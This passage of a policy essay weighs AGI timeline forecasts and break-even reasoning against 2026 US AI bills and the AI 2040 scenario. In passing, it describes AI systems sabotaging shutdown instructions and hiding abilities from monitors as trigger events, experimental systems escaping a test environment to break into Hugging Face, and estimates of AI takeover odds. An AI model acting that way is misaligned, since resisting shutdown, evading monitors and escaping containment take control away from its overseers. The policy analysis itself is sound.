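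Other tests have had more serious problems. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 system's score. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

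They find the situation worse for forecasting models. A single team or individual usually produces the influential ones, and other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Criticism by titotal brought to light a bug in the AI 2027 forecast, which suggests that such checks would be worthwhile.

For readers who have to use forecasts anyway, Sarma and colleagues rank the common signals about AGI:

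| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs more than computing power to improve |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes move them a lot |
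| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast adoption will be |

(Scaling laws are the regular improvements in AI systems that come from using more data and computing power.)

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Some are generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the companies investing the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, so investment and forecasts aren't really independent. The three-month claim predicts a specific date, so it falls in a "low" row. An advocate can't raise its rating by pointing to the growth in computing power, because that growth is compatible with every date in the earlier table.

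A result that nobody has independently reproduced may still be right, but analysts should expect it to contain undiscovered mistakes.

### Ask whether it suits the purpose

According to the philosopher Wendy Parker, evidence can confirm only that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not the model itself. A map of an underground railway, for example, is adequate for choosing a train but not for estimating the walking time between two stations. METR's trend was adequate for predicting that AI would soon outgrow METR's tests, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) later called the enlarged set of tests "nearly saturated". Predicting when AI will do a research institute's work is a much more demanding purpose.

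Health organisations use a system called GRADE to rate evidence, including evidence from models. In 2021 guidance, Jan Brożek and colleagues advise analysts to imagine the ideal model for their decision before they look at existing ones. Analysts then lower their confidence if the model or its inputs are weak, if results are imprecise or inconsistent, or if the evidence doesn't directly address the question, which GRADE calls indirectness.

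The ideal evidence for the three-month claim would come from AI systems attempting real three-month research projects, with experts judging the results. METR's tests differ in several ways, including their clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

METR also bases its task lengths on how long the work takes people with little background knowledge of it. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster. If a project that takes an insider three months would take a newcomer six, AI needs a METR horizon of 1,000 hours to complete it, one doubling more than the insider's time implies.

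Time horizons depend even more on the kind of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI is poor at interpreting images. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nobody has a comparable figure for research that lasts months. Software research might resemble METR's tasks, while laboratory biology might resemble them even less than making coffee does.

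However, AI could do most of the work in many three-month projects well before its horizon reaches 500 hours. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Many three-month projects contain parts that a researcher could separate and hand over to AI, although a person would still have to divide up the work and combine the results.

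An analyst using GRADE would probably give the three-month claim the lowest of the four grades, "very low", because the starting value is imprecise, the doubling times are inconsistent, and the evidence is indirect. This grade means that the true answer is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. It doesn't mean that the event won't happen, or that it will happen later.

### What the dates support

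The analyst can now combine the doubling time and the gap between tests and research in one table. A tenfold gap means AI's horizon for real research is a tenth as long as METR's figure. The gaps are illustrative, and the largest is taken from the lower figure for using a computer by sight. The table assumes the gaps stay the same as AI improves. The dates are for 50% success, starting from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026.

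| Doubling time | No gap | Tenfold gap | Fortyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | December 2027 | March 2029 | November 2029 |
| 196 days | November 2028 | August 2030 | September 2031 |

The first column supports the claim that if the horizon keeps doubling at any of the three rates, AI will complete half of 500-hour METR-style tasks before 2029. A critic who calls this absurd has to explain why growth will fall below its average rate since 2019. The table doesn't support mid-2028 as the date for real research, because only three of the nine dates are that early.

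Turning the table into a probability requires weights, which the data don't supply. Suppose one analyst gives the three doubling times weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, from fastest to slowest, and gives the three gaps the same weights, from smallest to largest. The chance of a date by mid-2028 is then 55%. A colleague who uses 20%, 40% and 40% for both gets 20%. Both have read the same METR pages, and neither has made a mistake. Each figure also assumes that one of the nine combinations is right, so both analysts still have to allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong.

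Modellers should also report their confidence separately from their probability estimates, as Rowe and Beard suggest. Beard and colleagues praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, for using different words for each. An event can be "likely" while confidence in that judgement is low. A minister who reads "between 20% and 55%, with very low confidence" can tell how much of the answer came from measurement, though the phrase is less quotable than "by mid-2028".

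Better measurements could narrow the range fairly soon. The horizon should pass 64 hours in September 2026 at the fastest of the three rates, in December 2026 at the middle one and in April 2027 at the slowest. But METR's current tasks are too short to distinguish between the rates.

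## How much the models should count in near-term decisions

A government can act before it knows which of the three rates is right by looking for a plan that would work at all of them. This is the main idea behind a family of methods called decision-making under deep uncertainty. Analysts start from a proposed plan and use models to find the futures in which it fails.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the best-known method in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. A computer tests a plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Analysts then look for conditions that the failures share, such as fast economic growth combined with expensive clean energy, and change the plan to handle those conditions. The purpose is to learn where the plan fails rather than to predict the future.

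The UK's Environment Agency takes a related approach to London's flood defences. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out different walls and barriers for different rates of sea-level rise, and the agency keeps measuring the water to decide which ones it will need. Waiting for measurements is fairly safe there because the sea rises by a few millimetres a year. Waiting may be riskier with AI, since forecasters disagree about whether a government would have even one year's notice.

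### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AGI. They advise officials to use forecasts for building scenarios, and warn against treating them as "point estimates to optimize around". Agencies would then plan for an early AGI as they already do for a war over Taiwan. (Large language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which its human authors directed, checked and revised.)

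Some policies depend more than others on when AGI arrives. Technical experts in government, the capacity to test AI systems and ways to track AI progress would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. The case for aggressive near-term safety requirements depends on an early date, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on a late one.

They also time each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, since a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need years to set up the benefit and retraining programmes. Under the shortest credible timelines, much of this preparation would come too late, so they recommend starting with whatever a government can do quickly.

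The review also recommends explicit triggers for officials to reassess their plans. It suggests two: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

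That history also supports firmer commitments. If governments ignored the earlier milestones, a promise to reassess may lead to little action. A legislature could commit in advance to a small step, such as a compulsory outside audit, and leave the larger decisions open.

Both triggers depend on measurements that governments don't have. The first, a time horizon of two working weeks (80 hours), is 2.3 doublings beyond the 16 hours at which METR's estimates stop being reliable. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, AI would reach 80 hours in October 2026 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 131 days. METR's current tasks couldn't confirm either date. The second trigger depends on data from the companies, and Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 may not use the trigger's definition of automation. A government would need a reporting law and better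 tests before it could rely on these triggers.

Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts, which would give one probability if the government adopts a policy and another if it doesn't. Policymakers need the difference between the two to decide whether to adopt the policy.

### Three policies in three futures

A small example with invented figures shows how a policy can look best by one standard but not by another. The figures give each policy's total cost in billions of dollars, including any damage it fails to prevent. "Prepare" means reports, audits and emergency plans. Each number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best policy for that future.

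| Policy | AI stays manageable | Danger with warnings | Sudden danger | Greatest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 300 (240) | 1,000 (800) | 800 | 19 |
| Prepare | 20 (20) | 60 (0) | 600 (400) | 400 | 27 |
| Pause | 500 (500) | 400 (340) | 200 (0) | 500 | 494 |

The last column assumes a 96% chance that AI stays manageable, a 3% chance of danger with warnings and a 1% chance of sudden danger. With those chances, waiting has the lowest expected cost. But preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. If the chances are 90%, 7% and 3%, the expected costs become 51, 40 and 484, and preparing has the lowest expected cost as well as the smallest maximum regret.

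Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust them. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change which policy it recommends. Suppose the options also include dismantling the largest data centres, at a cost of 900 in the first two futures and 50 in the third. Its greatest regret is 900, so the rule rejects it. But it reduces the lowest possible cost under sudden danger from 200 to 50, which raises the greatest regret of preparing from 400 to 550. The greatest regret of a pause is still 500, so the rule now recommends a pause. Regret is useful for identifying which mistakes would do the most harm, but a government shouldn't choose a policy by minimising it.

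### The break-even calculation

A break-even probability offers a way to use a rough estimate without pretending that it is exact. The full formula allows for measures that remove only part of a risk:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. A $1 billion measure that removes 5% of the risk is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A $1 trillion measure that removes half the risk is worth its cost only if that chance is above 20%.

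People who disagree about the risk by a factor of ten can therefore still agree about the cheap measure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Both medians were above the first threshold and below the second. But this comparison understates the case for the expensive measure, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as killing over a tenth of humanity, which would cost far more than $10 trillion. If the cost were $100 trillion, the second threshold would fall to 2%, and both medians would pass it, though the superforecasters' would only just do so.

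The share of the risk removed is often the least reliable number in the formula. If the $1 billion measure removes 0.05% of the risk instead of 5%, its threshold rises from 0.2% to 20%. If the $1 trillion measure removes only a tenth of the risk, it breaks even only if disaster is certain. The share can also be negative, for instance if careful companies obey a pause and reckless ones don't. In that case, no probability of disaster justifies the measure. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive provide almost no evidence about this share.

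### When the loss has no limit

Since the loss is in the denominator, a larger loss always lowers the threshold. This is what happens to the $1 trillion measure that removes half of the risk:

| Assumed loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 20% |
| Everyone alive today, at $10 million a life | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10¹⁶ future people, at $10 million a life | 1 in 50 billion |
| Unlimited | 0 |

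($10 million is close to the value that American regulators place on preventing one death. It is probably too high for the world as a whole, since people in poorer countries can pay less for safety.)

If a possible loss were unlimited, any measure that might help prevent it would be worth any sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small Pascal thinks the chance of being repaid is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. A government that reasoned this way would let whoever told the most extreme story determine its policy.

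Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several ways to avoid this problem. A government could cap the loss, for example by counting only people alive today. That removes the most extreme results, but the threshold in the table is still 1 in 40,000.

A government could also ignore very small chances. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and didn't worry about it. But any risk becomes small over a short enough period. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 3.7 million on any given day, so a government that applied Buffon's limit to each day separately could ignore the risk for the whole century. The limit makes sense only when applied to the total risk over the period a policy covers.

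A third reply, from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is to trust an estimate less when it is both enormous and poorly supported. Suppose an official expects a typical measure to bring $1 of benefit for each dollar spent, give or take $1, and an advocate claims $10, give or take $10. If both estimates follow bell curves, the official should now expect about $1.09. If the advocate claims $1,000, give or take $1,000, the official should expect about $1.001, so the larger claim has less effect. This result depends heavily on the assumption of bell curves. Some public measures, such as the eradication of smallpox, have repaid their cost many times over, and an official who allows for such cases should be more open to large claims.

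Opponents of a pause can make the same argument from unlimited losses by saying that advanced AI might prevent extinction by a pandemic or nuclear war. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, pausing and not pausing both have infinite expected losses, so comparing them can't show which is better.

Not every argument about extinction is a Pascal's mugging. A person who gives a 3% chance of disaster isn't asking anyone to act on a tiny probability, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely. One test is to replace the loss with a figure that the critic accepts and check whether the measure is still worth its cost. At a loss of $10 trillion, the $1 billion measure is worth it for anyone who puts the risk above 0.2%. The $1 trillion measure requires either a high probability or a much larger loss. Counting everyone alive today makes the loss large enough without including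 future generations, so Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about a made-up 1% still applies when the stakes are finite. The dispute is then about whether anyone can justify the 1% and the claim that the measure would halve it.

### Which measures need a contested model

In 2026 the US Congress had several bills on advanced AI before it, so the same questions can be asked about real proposals.

| Measure | Does it need a contested forecast? | Cost if the danger is small | Cost of delay if the danger is real |
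|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and audits | No | Paperwork, which weighs most on small firms | Warnings stay inside companies |
| A duty to be able to shut systems down | Hardly | Engineering work | Nobody can stop a system quickly |
| A power to suspend development when disaster seems imminent | Yes, each time officials use it | Lost services and possible abuse | The order comes too late |
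| An international pause | Yes | Possibly trillions in delayed growth | Possibly a disaster that nobody can undo |

#### Incident reports and audits

The main bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Government-licensed independent organisations would check the companies' work.

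Congress could justify this reporting requirement without a forecast of superintelligence. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that experimental systems had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Legislators can reasonably want to learn of the next such incident through a required report.

One known cost is funding for the government's AI standards centre. An earlier draft of the legislation authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the centre's work removed 1% of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, the $300 million would be worth spending if the disaster's probability were above 0.3%. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold would be 3%. Adding $700 million for the companies' compliance costs would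 raise the 0.3% threshold to 1%.

Although the law is meant to produce evidence, it could leave the public with less of it if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The law's supporters should therefore compare it with those state laws rather than with having no law.

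In mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December. When this Congress ends in early January 2027, any bill that hasn't passed lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

#### Shutdown powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to be able to restrict or shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after certain events. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of them: a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to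 be proportionate, so officials might first order a company to disable a single capability.

People can observe these events, so the power depends less on forecasts than the one in the FRONTIER Act does. Under that act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official using that power has to predict a catastrophe, and a court may have to decide whether the prediction was good enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, wants the government to be able to act earlier, by making companies fix gaps that auditors have found in their safeguards. That would require less forecasting, because the gaps already exist.

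Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use a federal kill switch in time. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. His first objection applies mainly to the government's power to order a shutdown. A company would still benefit from being able to shut down its own system quickly, even if the government never ordered it to.

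The two parts of the bill have separate break-even points. Keeping a system ready for shutdown takes some engineering work every year. Using the switch wrongly could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the system. If a one-day shutdown costs $2 billion and would have a 50% chance of preventing $100 billion in damage from a real danger, officials should order it when they think the danger is at least 4% likely to be real. They can easily reverse the order the next day, but a government with the power to shut systems down may use it for other purposes.

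Scenarios can reveal a different weakness in the bill even if people disagree about how likely they are. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous systems do research inside the company that built them. The bill would apparently not cover a system used only in that way, and it might not cover an experimental system like those in the Hugging Face incident. A legislator who thinks *AI 2027* is very unlikely could still close that gap, since doing so would have few downsides.

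News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, which would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, which was enough to block it. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Paul's example is a good reason to limit a law to the most powerful systems, as the House bill does.

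#### A pause

Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The case for an international pause rests on many more assumptions than the case for an audit. It assumes that dangerous AI is near enough for the pause to matter, that other countries will comply, and that the time gained will make AI safer.

The claim that a pause is obviously too expensive also depends on a forecast, and the economic model behind it is no better tested than the forecasts of disaster. In the earlier growth example, a one-year pause costs about $3 trillion over a decade if AI would add one percentage point to annual growth. If the pause halves the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, it is worth that cost only if the disaster is at least 60% likely without the pause. If AI would add a tenth of a point, the cost is $300 billion and the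 threshold is 6%.

Sarma and colleagues warn that both kinds of error are easy to misjudge. A disaster that follows a failure to prepare is vivid, and people know whom to blame, while the harm from a bad rule is spread out and slow to appear, since nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. They add that fear of catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

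Governments can lift a pause, but that would not restore the earlier situation, because chips would have kept accumulating. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), expects that if a deal to pause collapsed, companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Progress could then be faster than if nobody had paused.

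Preparing for a possible pause is much cheaper than starting one. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost of the equipment for checking that countries comply at less than $10 billion. Suppose it costs $5 billion, there is a 10% chance that governments ever use it, and a deal would halve the risk of disaster. The equipment then removes 5% of the risk on average. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the equipment is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 1%. Developing it now, as Kokotajlo recommends, therefore makes sense even for many people who would vote against a pause.

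### AI 2040 as a test of a plan

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down. They count their chips, inspect each other's data centres and make nearly all AI research public. In 2035 they stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use the next few years to learn how to make stronger systems safe.

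The team calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone works out in detail how they would happen and what would follow. The method is close to the use of models that Lempert and his colleagues recommend, although it examines one story instead of thousands of simulations.

The exercise produced some conclusions that matter to people who want a slowdown. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimated that 1.5% of existing chips could stay hidden, and that a country could use them to build a decisive AI in somewhat more than a decade. Arms control agreements also tend to break down, and cheaper chips would eventually make secret projects impossible to find. An indefinite slowdown might therefore fail, and a good plan has to include what people will do with the time. These are reasons to limit how long a pause lasts,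 even for someone who rejects the scenario's dates.

#### The authors' own odds

The team doesn't expect its plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", and a chance of total catastrophe of roughly 15% even if it does happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a slightly lower range from one of the scenario's supplements, which also compares the alternatives. The estimates of avoiding a takeover by AI are those of Eli Lifland, and the last column shows the range across five of the authors:

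| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

These are the kind of conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues ask for, and unlike a single probability of doom, they can be used to compare policies. On Lifland's figures, replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, and replacing it with domestic regulation raises it by 20. Raising the chance of Plan A by one point therefore reduces the risk of takeover as much as raising the chance of domestic regulation by 2.35 points. If the same effort by campaigners could raise the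 chance of domestic regulation by more than 2.35 times as much as the chance of Plan A, they should work on domestic regulation instead.

Lifland says he isn't at all confident in the exact numbers, which all come from one small team. The team's members disagree most about the race. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 70% to 81% under Plan A, but at anywhere from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) if the race continues. The plan therefore adds at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's. Someone who thinks the chance is 99% even in a race could expect at most one more point from the plan, and would have no reason to adopt it based on the table.

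#### The politics that the plan assumes

The most common criticism is that the scenario takes for granted the political change it needs. Its supporters admit this. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "assumes the government does what we recommend", and Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the text, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while other countries behave believably.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the story depends on American leaders accepting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader argued that most politicians would not connect AI with China in this way. The reader also thought the team had overlooked a simpler and more popular response, a government takeover of the AI companies.

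It is reasonable to assume that a government adopts a plan when the question is whether the plan would then work. But someone choosing what to campaign for also needs to know how likely the government is to adopt the plan and what would happen if it were only partly carried out. If the United States slowed down without an agreement, or signed one and left it after an election, it might be worse off than under either Plan A or its rivals. The scenario gives these cases much less attention than success.

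Kokotajlo has since said he also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would make a deal more likely. Hamamoto reports that the team published tentative proposals for such rules in August. In September Kokotajlo advised a Senate subcommittee to limit how much computing power companies use to automate AI research. Critics of the scenario's politics therefore seem to have been right on an important point, and publishing the plan in detail made the problem easier to find.

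#### One future for every plan

*AI 2040* compares several plans but starts them all from the same fork in 2029, when powerful AI is about a year away. In the terms of the earlier table, it fills in several rows but only one column, leaving out the future in which AI stays manageable.

That gap matters because a mistaken slowdown would do its harm there. Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A would still bring astonishing growth and cures for disease, so even people who dislike delay should be satisfied. It adds that if AI is on course only for some useful inventions in the 2040s, then its author is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter much either way. A commenter replied that slowing AI in that world would delay those inventions and make people worse off "for no reason".

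The reader has a point. Two governments might sign a treaty out of fear of an intelligence explosion that was never coming, and the treaty's inspections and chip limits would still have costs. According to Hamamoto, the economist James Pethokoukis has a similar doubt about the scenario's economy, and called its growth of about 50% in a single year close to fantasy. Much slower growth would leave much less new wealth to compensate people for the delay. A fuller test would run Plan A through futures where AI stalls, China refuses, or the agreement collapses in its third year.

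### Choosing scenarios without hiding the probabilities

Some critics say that scenario planning only hides the probabilities. An agency can prepare for perhaps five of the endless possible futures, and it leaves out an alien landing because it thinks one is too unlikely. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to pick scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", but deciding whether a scenario is plausible already requires a judgement about its probability.

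The objection is correct, and the earlier table shows that whoever writes the scenarios can determine the recommendation without assigning any probabilities. Without the column for sudden danger, the greatest regrets are 240 for waiting, 20 for preparing and 500 for a pause, so the rule clearly favors preparing. If the planners keep that column but double its three costs to represent a worse disaster, the greatest regret of preparing rises to 800 while that of a pause stays at 500, so the rule now recommends a pause.

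The method can reduce how precise the probabilities have to be. With the original costs, and leaving aside the future with warnings, waiting is best if the chance of sudden danger is below about 5%, a pause is best if it is above about 55%, and preparing is best in between. An official who can't choose between 10% and 40% doesn't have to, because both lead to the same policy. Disagreement affects the decision only when people's estimates fall on different sides of 5% or 55%, and those people can concentrate on evidence about whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

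Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because a good story makes an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, but the average estimate for it was about three times as high. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* contain many such details, and so does a story about how regulation allowed China to win.

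An agency can limit both problems by writing down roughly how probable each scenario would have to be to change the recommended policy. It can also publish the scenarios it rejected and invite opponents of the policy to add one of their own. A sceptic might add a future in which AI progress stalls after an expensive treaty, while someone worried about extinction might add one in which the first clear warning comes too late to act on.
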